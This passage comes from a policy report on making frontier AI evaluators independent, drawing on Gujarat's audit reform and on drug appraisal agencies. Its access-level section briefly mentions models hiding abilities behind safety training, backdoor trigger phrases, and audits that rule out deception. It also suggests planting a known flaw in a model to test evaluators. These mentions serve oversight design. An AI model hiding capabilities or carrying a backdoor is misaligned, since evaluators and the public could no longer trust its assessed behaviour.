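Towards the end, the researchers also re-checked some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, those auditors had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit. The re-checks put 59% above it. Auditors had reported a great many readings just under the limit, where a plant is legal but not suspiciously clean. This table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

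| Plants | Auditors' readings | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor, paid from the pool | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Plants had good reason to take an accurate report seriously, because the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. An accurate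 AI evaluation would probably have less effect if no official acted on it.

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, the flat fee, the re-checks and the accuracy bonus as one package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. With only re-checks, for instance, plants would still hire their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to be known as lenient. The bonus may have had an effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped when it began. But the researchers introduced it for all the assigned auditors at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

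In the trial's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more honestly when someone other than the company they were auditing had assigned and paid them. Hiring people of good character may therefore do less for independence than changing how they get their work.

The old system already had certification, a limit on repeat audits and the threat of removal, and a licensing system for AI evaluators might have similar safeguards. Those safeguards failed because the board rarely looked closely at the audits. The FRONTIER Act's power to revoke a licence could fail for the same reason unless officials regularly repeat some of the licensed evaluators' work.

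In 2015 the board extended random assignment to the whole state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong. Software now picks each auditor, so neither the auditors nor the officials can influence the choice. The plants still pay the auditors, but at a fixed price.

### NICE's fees

Taxpayers paid for NICE's appraisals until 2019. By then demand for appraisals was rising and NICE's government funding had fallen, from £66.4 million in 2013–14 to £51.2 million in 2018–19, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE's technology appraisal*. The government decided that manufacturers should pay instead. A standard appraisal cost them £126,000 in the first year (NICE's *Technology Appraisals charging procedure*) and £186,100 by 2025–26 (NICE's *Costs*). Small companies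 pay a quarter of that.

The law requires NICE to recover the cost of each appraisal from the company that expects to sell the drug (NICE, *Charging procedure*). NICE sends the invoice five months before the appraisal begins, and the company has 30 days to pay (NICE, *Technology appraisals and highly specialised technologies charging timeline*). If the company doesn't pay, NICE can pause the work (NICE, *Fees for technology appraisals and highly specialised technologies*). Most companies have therefore paid in full before they submit any evidence, though small companies can pay in instalments. The fee is the same whether NICE approves or refuses the drug.

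The university team works under a separate commission, so if it rejects a manufacturer's assumptions, it has no contract with that manufacturer to lose.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE's technology appraisal and highly specialised technology work programmes* (2018) reports that 48 of the 78 respondents to its consultation opposed the main proposal on fees. Companies and NHS bodies both worried that fees would harm NICE's reputation for impartiality, and some NHS respondents predicted that manufacturers who paid would come to expect more influence. Companies did hope the fees would give them an opening to negotiate reforms to the appraisal process, according to Pink Sheet's *As Appraisal Fees Loom, NICE Says No To Industry Calls For Reform*, but NICE refused to negotiate.

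The ABPI, the manufacturers' trade body, suggested a pooled levy instead. Companies already make payments under national schemes that control spending on medicines, and the government would have raised those payments slightly and given the extra money to NICE. NICE's income would then not have depended on any one company's appraisal, which is roughly how IQWiG's levy works in Germany. The government replied that it had no legal power to do this because the law allowed charges only in connection with making recommendations. It also thought companies with few appraisals would dislike paying for everyone else's.

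Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the fees changed NICE's decisions. The government was confident that they would not, because independent committees make the recommendations by published methods and the fee is due whatever they decide. Those are good reasons to expect little effect, but they aren't evidence of what happened. ABPI's finding that committees increasingly side with the university teams suggests that they aren't becoming more lenient, but the data begin years after the fees were introduced, so they can't show what the fees changed.

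A single manufacturer probably has little leverage over NICE, since the fee is small compared with the sales that follow a recommendation. The industry as a whole has more leverage. pharmaphorum's *NICE to consult on inflation-busting fee increases* quotes a NICE associate director as saying that the fees had not yet covered the cost of appraisals. An agency that regularly needs to raise its fees has some reason to avoid conflict with the manufacturers that pay them.

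### Developers that choose and pay

An AI developer usually has much more control over its evaluation than a manufacturer has at NICE. Under an accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026, developers are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assurance and stands to gain from stricter standards, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

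Under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, the developer also chooses and pays the auditor for its yearly audits. In September, California's governor signed AB 1405, the register of auditors, and SB 813, which now sets standards for independent verification organizations, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the leading developers, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Standards and a register can keep out unqualified evaluators, but a developer can still look for the most lenient evaluator on the register.

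The FRONTIER Act bans tying an auditor's pay to its findings, but the ban doesn't cover whether the auditor is hired again. The Center for Democracy and Technology had warned the US government that companies might avoid hiring truly rigorous auditors, according to NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. This could be a large problem for AI evaluators, which may have only three or four possible clients among the leading developers. Each contract could then be a large share of an evaluator's income, whereas an accountant with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one.

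One argument for letting developers choose their evaluator is that some have reason to pay for a strict one. A developer that wants to convince governments or large customers gains little from an evaluator known for going easy. This didn't happen in Gujarat, where most plants only needed a report showing that they were within the limits. Developers are more likely to choose a strict evaluator when readers of the report can tell good work from bad and will take their business elsewhere if they don't like what they read. A developer that needs an audit only to satisfy a law has much less reason to pay for a rigorous one.

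### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics test showed that the terms attached to funding can matter as much as the funding itself. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems on which the previous best score was 2.0%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test, which the non-profit research group Epoch AI had created. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems without knowing about OpenAI's funding, according to a post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Another post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, noted that the first four versions of Epoch AI's paper had not mentioned OpenAI's support.

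Epoch AI then published its own account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November 2024 and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

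Critics called the affair "manipulative and disgraceful", according to the headline of Meyer's report for Fortune (2025). None of these accounts shows that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch AI's staff were lenient. But OpenAI had paid for an independent test and announced a score before anyone independent could confirm it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate. The Decoder reported that he told readers Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

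A different funder, or a better contract with the same one, would have removed some of the suspicion. Epoch AI could have insisted on keeping all the solutions to itself and naming its sponsor from the first day. It has since promised to disclose such arrangements at the outset. Epoch AI's list of its funders shows that it also received $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. Philanthropic money can also raise suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

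### A clearinghouse for AI evaluations

The closest proposal to the Gujarat reform is Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They want a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they could not choose their auditors or threaten to replace them. Garcia and Siegel Singh would leave testing to private firms because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less expert and less independent of party politics.

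The main weakness is that developers can opt out. Gujarat could close a plant that did not submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the trial submitted none in a given year. A developer that expected a tough auditor could stay outside the clearinghouse. Congress could address this by combining the proposal with the FRONTIER Act, which would already require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator. Congress would only have to let the clearinghouse choose the evaluator.

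Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where many firms could take the same measurements. AI evaluators may specialise in different areas, such as biological weapons or hacking, and for some tests only two or three teams may be good enough. The clearinghouse could draw at random from the qualified teams, which would still deny the developer the choice. Developers would reasonably worry about showing their most sensitive systems to a firm they had not picked. They could have a right to object on set grounds, such as poor security or work for a competitor, though a broad right to object would give them back much of their control.

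Re-checks are harder to adapt to AI evaluation because two competent teams testing the same model may honestly disagree, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might therefore encourage evaluators to be conventional rather than accurate. The clearinghouse could reduce this problem by having the second team repeat the first team's exact procedure. That would catch invented or badly recorded results, but not a test that was too easy from the start.

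Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. Having an outside body run the fund would help address the competition law concerns that can arise when rivals pool their money. The fund would pay only assessors with sound security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). If developers contributed voluntarily, the fund could start without waiting for Congress. But they could stop contributing after a bad report, so a compulsory levy like IQWiG's would be safer.

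### What would settle the question

The Gujarat trial has no equivalent in AI. There are too few leading developers to assign some companies to one system and some to another, but researchers could randomise individual evaluations. Each time a developer prepared a new model, they would randomly assign some tests to an evaluator chosen by the developer and the rest to one chosen by a neutral body, for the same fee. A second team would then repeat a sample of the tests without knowing who had chosen the first evaluator. If the evaluators chosen by developers missed or understated more problems than the assigned ones, this would show that choice matters even when the fee is the same. A further trial could use only assigned evaluators and vary whether the developer or a common pool paid them.

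Researchers could avoid the difficulty of comparing test results by planting a flaw themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention theoretical work by Rahman on contracts in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a developer and a government institute could train a known flaw into a copy of a model and give it to evaluators hired in different ways. Comparing the evaluators' working notes with their final reports would show whether they missed the flaw or found it and left it out.

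NICE's fees would be easier to study because the appraisals have already happened. Large companies pay four times as much as small ones, so if higher fees made NICE more lenient, large companies' chances of approval should have improved after 2019 relative to those of small companies. Researchers would have to account for differences between the drugs, but NICE's later changes to its methods would be less of a problem for this comparison because they applied to companies of every size.

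The results would affect how much a law needs to change. If most of the bias comes from letting developers choose their evaluators, the law would only have to end that choice, and developers could keep paying evaluators directly. If an assigned evaluator still favours the company that pays it, the money should come from a levy or taxes. If most of the improvement comes from re-checks, the FRONTIER Act's system could stay in place, provided officials ordered enough repeat assessments. For now, a legislature that wants Gujarat's results would do well to copy all of its reforms, since nobody knows which ones it could safely leave out.

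## Finding experts who are both competent and independent

Even if the company can't choose its evaluator, a good one may not be available. The doctors who know a new cancer drug best are often those who ran its trials, usually with the manufacturer's money. Likewise, most people who have trained a leading AI model did so while working for a developer. An agency that turns such people away may misunderstand the evidence, but if it lets them decide, it may end up with the company's view of it.

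An agency can exclude experts who have ties to the company. It can let them take part fully once they disclose those ties, and trust colleagues and readers to take the ties into account. Or it can hear their evidence but keep them out of the decision, as ICER does with the doctors and patients who advise its voting committees. Most agencies mix these approaches, and they differ mainly in which ties they count and how far back they look.

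### How NICE divides the work

NICE needs fewer insiders than one might expect, because it gets different kinds of expertise from different people. The university teams mostly contribute skill in statistics and economic modelling, which they can apply to almost any drug. A health economist can find weak points in a manufacturer's model without having worked on the drug. Doctors and patients supply knowledge of the disease.

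NICE (2025) sets out three possible responses when a committee member declares an interest: the member can take part as normal, join the discussion but not the decision, or stay out of the topic altogether. Members who own shares in the drug's manufacturer, or who earn consultancy fees for work on the drug or its comparator, have to leave the meeting for that item. If the manufacturer paid a member for advice on another drug, the member can usually declare the payment and stay, unless most of their income comes from that company. NICE does not appoint people whose interests would probably exclude them from more than half of a committee's discussions.

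These rules are fairly lenient about past interests. Members declare interests from the previous 12 months, and older ones only if they might affect the member's judgment. Someone who has sold their shares can often take part. NICE checks declarations against public sources, including a register of drug companies' payments to doctors, but it can only encourage doctors to let companies name them there.

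NICE tries to find expert witnesses without serious conflicts of interest. Because witnesses don't take part in the decision, it can still invite one with a serious conflict if the committee's work would otherwise suffer badly. NICE gives the example of a field with very few experts, where doctors and companies have developed new technologies together. Advanced AI fits that description fairly well.

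### The French diabetes guideline

The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), France's HTA agency, also writes treatment guidelines for doctors. In 2006 it published one on drugs for type 2 diabetes. Formindep, a non-profit that campaigns for independent medical education, accused HAS of breaking the law on conflicts of interest and asked it to withdraw the guideline. HAS refused, and Formindep sued.

Lenzer reports in *French guidelines are withdrawn after court finds potential bias among authors* that Formindep's founder, Philippe Foucras, said he and his colleagues had found undeclared ties by searching Google, Google Scholar and the medical website Medscape. They also alleged that the working group's chair had a major financial conflict of interest and that four members had filed no public declaration. HAS's director at the time, Laurent Degos, replied that the agency's rules allowed it to use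 experts with conflicts of interest when their knowledge was important enough, and that it had disclosed their ties on its website.

That defence depended on HAS having complete records. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered it to produce the declarations, but HAS could find them for only 23 of the group's 27 members. In the Conseil d'État's *N° 334396* (2011), the judges said they could not check whether the other four had conflicts. They annulled HAS's refusal to withdraw the guideline and gave it 15 days to do so. HAS lost because it could not show that its experts were impartial, although the court did not find that anyone had slanted the advice towards a manufacturer.

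HAS then withdrew its Alzheimer's guideline without waiting for a ruling, and began reviewing every guideline it had issued since 2005. In September 2011 it suspended six more for the same flaw, including ones on stroke and depression. Prescrire's *Guides de pratique clinique* (2012) put the year's total at nine, but the journal later printed a correction because HAS said one of them had never existed. HAS left the six suspended guidelines on its website and told doctors they could keep using them alongside other evidence.

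Gérard Raymond, who led the French diabetics' association, called the ruling a "non-event" in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un non-événement*. He argued that it concerned procedure rather than treatment, so no doctor would change a prescription because of it. But Formindep told Lenzer that Prescrire had separately reviewed the diabetes guideline and found too little evidence for glitazones, a class of drugs that France had since banned. This makes the missing declarations harder to dismiss as a procedural matter, though it doesn't prove that company ties influenced the guideline.

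### What HAS does now

The ruling came during a scandal over Mediator, a drug believed to have killed between 500 and 2,000 people in France. A law passed that December tightened the rules on experts' declarations and made companies publish the benefits they give to people working in health care.

The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS) now vets experts before sending them any documents, according to its *Déclarations d'intérêts et gestion des conflits d'intérêts* (2023). Experts declare their ties from the past five years, and staff compare the declarations with the companies' published payments. An ethics officer then advises whether each expert can take part. Anyone who knowingly leaves out a tie risks a €30,000 fine, and anyone who takes part despite a conflict risks five years in prison.

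HAS can still use an expert with a conflict of interest if that person's knowledge is indispensable, but its staff must show that they could not find anyone equally qualified without a conflict. The expert can speak or submit written evidence but cannot help draft the conclusions. HAS explains in an annex why it needed that person.

According to Haute Autorité de santé (HAS, 2022), its ethics officer received 3,154 names in 2021, rejected 32 and asked for 30 recusals. Staff had already dropped the obvious cases, so a rejection rate of about 1% doesn't show that conflicts are rare. Many names also appeared repeatedly. HAS checks its eight board members two to four times a week, so they alone probably account for 700 to 1,400 of the entries.

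The same annual report shows how much the system depended on a few people. When the ethics officer's assistant went on sick leave in July 2021, HAS stopped its regular checks on whether staff and committee members had up-to-date declarations. The officer also described an employee who had filed no declaration since 2017 because he had no mobile phone to receive his login details.

The need for speed also caused problems. When the government wanted urgent advice on Covid-19, HAS excused the people who helped from filing declarations of interests, and the ethics officer instead summarised what companies had reported giving them. An AI evaluator under similar time pressure could do the same only if developers had to publish their payments to experts.

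### Did France run out of experts?

French agencies complained that the stricter rules made experts harder to find. Milon (2016) collected the arguments in *Rapport d'information*, a report to the French Senate. Agnès Buzyn, then head of the national cancer institute, told senators that on very specialised subjects the institute sometimes could not find a single expert without ties, in France or abroad, and so could not give an opinion. When it did use completely independent experts, critics sometimes called their advice inept. She thought France put too much weight on independence and too little on the quality of the advice.

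Formindep replied that there were enough independent experts. France's national auditors pointed out that the agencies had not documented the shortage they complained of. Buzyn and Formindep could both be right, since a country may have plenty of independent doctors who can judge a blood pressure drug but none who can judge a treatment for a very rare cancer. Milon also noted that agencies could still hear from specialists with conflicts of interest, so they lost less knowledge under the rules than the researchers had suggested.

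The number of independent experts available also depends on how agencies and employers treat them. An official at HAS told the senators that French teaching hospitals push doctors to work with industry, because this brings research to France and gives patients early access to new treatments. The auditors wanted hospitals to give doctors more career credit for public expert work. France's drug safety agency thought the pay for this work was too low for the workload. If advising an agency is badly paid and doesn't help a doctor's career, few independent doctors will volunteer, and the agency may wrongly conclude that few exist.

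### The EU's joint assessments

Since January 2025, EU countries have assessed the clinical evidence on new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, together. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2745* (2024) sets out in advance what each kind of tie prevents a person from doing. These are some of the main rules:

| Tie to a manufacturer | Chairs | Assessors, doctors and patients |
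|---|---|---|
| Current job or shares | No joint work at all | No joint work at all |
| Executive job in the past five years | Cannot become chair | Cannot work on that company's drugs in the same therapeutic area |
| Job or advisory work on a particular drug in the past three years | Cannot become chair | Cannot work on assessments involving that drug |
| Now running a trial the company sponsors | Cannot become chair | Cannot work on any of that company's drugs |
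| More than about €1,000 for talks or conferences in the past three years | Must step aside for that company's drugs | Cannot work on that company's drugs in the same therapeutic area |

The restrictions apply whether the company's drug is the one under assessment or a patented comparator. Unpaid advice also counts. Someone who hides a tie deliberately or through gross negligence can lose the right to take part for up to two years.

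Doctors who run trials are the hardest to replace, especially for rare diseases, where a few specialists may treat most of the patients. The regulation therefore lets the Commission propose involving an expert with conflicts of interest if no suitable expert is free of them, or if an exclusion would leave an assessment without any patient or doctor.

Critics doubt that this will be enough. vfa's *Comment on the commission implementing regulation (EU)* called for disclosure instead of exclusion. The vfa represents drug manufacturers in Germany, which would benefit if their advisers could take part. But Delaye's *Strengthening conflict of interest management in European Health Technology Assessments*, written for an alliance of rare-disease patients, supported the rules' aim but also wanted changes. Remap Consulting's *Conflict-of-interest management rules and implications for orphan medicinal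 product assessments* (2026) warned that the rules could exclude the people best able to judge drugs for rare diseases. Gentilini and Parvanonva's *Managing experts' conflicts of interest in the EU joint clinical assessment* (2024) identified a risk that most of the experts would come from a few countries.

The early figures don't settle the argument. According to Spony (2026), in *HTA Regulation*, the EU had 13 joint assessments under way by February 2026, and 30 patients, carers and clinicians had helped to define what they should cover. That is just over two per assessment, so the rules have not stopped experts from taking part. But the figures leave out people the Commission turned away and people who read the form and decided not to apply. Walters, Reklos and colleagues, in *Transparency Tested*, counted 27 declared conflicts among 190 representatives in the EU's working subgroups. Those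 representatives come from national agencies, which can usually send someone else, whereas one of the few specialists in a rare disease is much harder to replace.

Joint assessment will face a harder test in January 2028, when it will extend to drugs for rare diseases in general, according to the European Commission. The Commission must report that same month on how the system is working, which is too early to cover most of those drugs.

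### How many AI evaluators need to be insiders?

Independent experts are hard to find in AI, as they are in rare diseases. A few companies employ many of the AI specialists. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Taken literally, this would mean hiring people who have trained the most advanced models, and nearly all of them have worked for a developer.

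Many evaluations don't need former insiders. Security specialists can test how well a model hacks, and biologists can judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. Former insiders are most useful for examining how a developer trained its model and for noticing what it has left out of its records. An evaluator could follow NICE and HAS by having a few former insiders give evidence while people without ties write the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors without the full range of skills use subcontractors or form consortia, and that accreditation include endorsements for particular specialties.

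Letting insiders testify works only if the people who decide can tell when a witness is wrong. A NICE committee can check what the manufacturer's experts say against a university team's analysis. An AI panel that had only former employees' accounts to go on would depend on those employees almost as much as if they had a vote.

A permanent ban on developers' former employees would exclude AVERI's Miles Brundage and Apollo's Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked at OpenAI. Former employees are also not necessarily loyal to the company, and some leave because they disagree with it. NICE counts strong published opinions as an interest too, and on contentious topics tries to balance them within the committee. An AI evaluator could do the same with people who have taken public positions on how dangerous AI is.

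The EU's health rules would suit AI evaluation in some ways but not others. Someone who had left one of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI could still evaluate the other four. But the rules also exclude people from assessments where their former employer makes the comparator. AI evaluators often compare a new model with its rivals, so a former employee of any leading developer could be excluded from most evaluations. An AI version could drop the comparator rule for past jobs but keep it for shares, since a shareholder in one developer might gain from a harsh report on another. Anyone still holding shares from a former job would have to sell them first, which may be difficult if the company is private.

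Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to publish declarations of interests. The AI Office must also manage potential conflicts. A strict reading of the independence requirement could exclude an academic who advises a small start-up with no connection to the model in question. NICE would probably let that person declare the work and stay.

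### Moving between evaluators and developers

The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose have different costs for people joining an evaluator and people leaving one.

Making experts wait before they join an evaluation body lets their knowledge go out of date. Someone who helped to develop a drug three years ago probably still understands that type of drug, but Tarassenko estimates that there are three generations of AI models a year, so a three-year wait would span nine. A former employee of an AI developer could start evaluating other companies' models straight away and wait a year or so before evaluating their old company's.

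Making staff wait before they can move to the private sector deters some people from joining an evaluator. HAS instead reviews moves case by case. For three years after leaving, former staff must get the agency's opinion before they take a private-sector job. HAS compares the new job with the person's recent work and can approve it, attach conditions or declare it incompatible. A separate national authority reviews moves by the most senior staff.

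AI evaluators would find such a rule harder to enforce, because the obvious private employers for their staff are the developers they test. A young researcher might turn down a government job if it meant giving up a developer's salary for years afterwards, especially when the government already pays less. The evaluator could pay people during the wait, though this would add to its costs. Or it could apply the wait only to the developers a person had evaluated, and take that person off the work as soon as they began discussing a job. The EU's health rules similarly require an expert who intends to work for a manufacturer to declare it immediately, even before signing a contract.

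Secondments, in which a developer lends staff to an evaluator, would solve the skills problem quickly but create a worse conflict of interest, because the staff expect to return to the developer. Under the EU's health rules, a company's current employee could not take part. A developer's engineer could still explain a system to evaluators, as a manufacturer's staff answer questions at NICE.

None of these rules stops evaluators from befriending developers' staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are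 almost their friends.

Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents would be as useless to them as none. NICE's university teams can keep their distance more easily, because they can do much of their work with a spreadsheet and written questions. AI evaluators could rotate staff, as Leicht suggests, and have colleagues who have never worked inside the developer write the final report.

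Whether strict rules would leave enough people depends on how many evaluators a country wants. A body the size of the UK institute could apply them more easily than one with the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues had in mind. Evaluation bodies could help answer the question by publishing how many of their staff a three-year rule would exclude, and from which kinds of work. They could also adopt HAS's rule that anyone who wants to use a conflicted expert must first show they looked for an independent one. After a few years, the records of those searches would show where the shortages are. French agencies could not show this when the auditors asked.

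## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

Independent experts are of little use if the company controls what they can see, and even evaluators who see the evidence may need the company's permission to publish it. HTA agencies have struggled with both problems. One German case shows how an agency can obtain evidence it has no power to demand.

### Reboxetine

Reboxetine is an antidepressant that went on sale in several European countries in the late 1990s. The G-BA asked IQWiG to assess it along with two other antidepressants. IQWiG found signs of trials that the manufacturer, Pfizer, had never published in full. It asked Pfizer for the missing results, but Pfizer did not provide them.

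In June 2009 IQWiG published a preliminary report on reboxetine. IQWiG had no usable data on most of the patients in the trials, and it refused to judge the drug on the rest. It concluded that nobody had shown reboxetine to have any benefit, and said publicly that Pfizer was withholding evidence. Pfizer then handed over the missing trials, and IQWiG used them in its final report that November.

Dirk Eyding and his co-authors published the full analysis in the BMJ in 2010. It covered 13 trials with 4,098 patients, and the data on 3,033 of them (74%) had been unpublished. The published trials overstated reboxetine's benefit over a placebo by up to 115%, and its benefit compared with SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, by up to 23%.

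With all the trials included, the odds that a patient would respond to treatment were 24% higher on reboxetine than on a placebo, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% lower to 56% higher, so the difference could have been due to chance. The odds were 20% lower on reboxetine than on SSRIs. Patients on reboxetine were also more likely than those on a placebo to stop treatment because of side effects. Eyding and his co-authors called the drug ineffective and potentially harmful.

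The G-BA later stopped public insurers from paying for reboxetine. The UK drug regulator reviewed the evidence again in 2011, using the same trials, but left the drug on the market because it still thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

IQWiG succeeded because it counted the missing evidence against Pfizer. Suppose the maker of the imaginary lung drug had run two trials of equal size, one showing a gain of 0.6 QALY and the other showing none. If the agency ignores trials it can't see, the company gains by hiding the second trial, because the drug then appears to add 0.6 QALY instead of 0.3. At an extra cost of £19,800, this lowers the apparent cost per QALY from £66,000 to £33,000. If the agency instead finds no benefit until it has every trial, the company does better by handing over both. Germany's 2011 law on new drugs made this approach a general rule by treating the added benefit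 as unproven if a dossier is incomplete.

The rule works only if the evaluator knows that something is missing. Clinical trials are hard to hide completely, since they involve hospitals, ethics committees and regulators, and researchers mention them in other papers. But an AI developer can test a model hundreds of times in its own data centre without anyone outside finding out. For the rule to work in AI, developers would have to keep a list of the tests they run and let evaluators check it.

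### How much of a model an evaluator can examine

AI evaluators also need a way to describe how much they were allowed to see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into the model itself, information about it, and time to test it. They then propose three access levels:

| Access level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
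|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black box: ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey box: see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White box: see all of its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

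With black-box access, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a model that fails a dangerous task can't do it or is refusing. A developer can help by supplying a version that doesn't refuse requests and by letting the evaluator read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Grey-box access can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 700 attempts to have a 50% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can also read the probabilities might find it almost immediately, if they know what answer to look for.

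White-box access lets evaluators retrain the model to check for abilities that its safety training has hidden. It also lets them look for a backdoor, a secret trigger phrase that changes how the model behaves. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. It allows for three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these, in that order, to their three levels of access, which makes "best practice" the weakest standard. If the AI Office accepts that reading, a developer could meet the standard for a low-risk model by letting evaluators do little more than ask it questions.

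Even complete access to a model would not reveal whether the developer follows its own safety rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore rate the whole audit on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on its conclusions.

An AAL-1 audit covers particular systems over a limited period. The auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can say little about the rest of its work. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for advanced AI in general.

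At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them, and consider risks across the company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

At AAL-3, auditors would take even less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4, they would check continuously and could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

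A developer might claim, for example, that only ten employees can copy its most advanced model. At AAL-1, an auditor might have to accept a written assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor might read the access records and interview the security staff. At AAL-3, they might compare those records with others across the company, and at AAL-4, they would need to be able to tell whether the records were faked.

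HTA agencies rarely need to reach that top level on their own. Drug regulators inspect the sites that run trials, and NICE can ask regulators for their copies of a manufacturer's data. Most AI evaluators cannot rely on a regulator having already checked the developer's records.

### What evaluators get in practice

Most evaluators get much less than AL3. Charnock and colleagues found that they usually had black-box access, limited information that they often couldn't verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

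METR's access improved greatly in 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read the models' reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence on how well the companies could control their AI agents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell had described on-site evaluation as the best arrangement but not yet feasible.

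This access still depends on the developer's consent, and it varies from one evaluation to the next. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to do under older terms. The reviewers worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. British law did not require a test before the model's release, so the government could not withhold approval as NICE can.

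Developers have reasons to be careful about access. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone with grey-box access might work out details of a model's size and design, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

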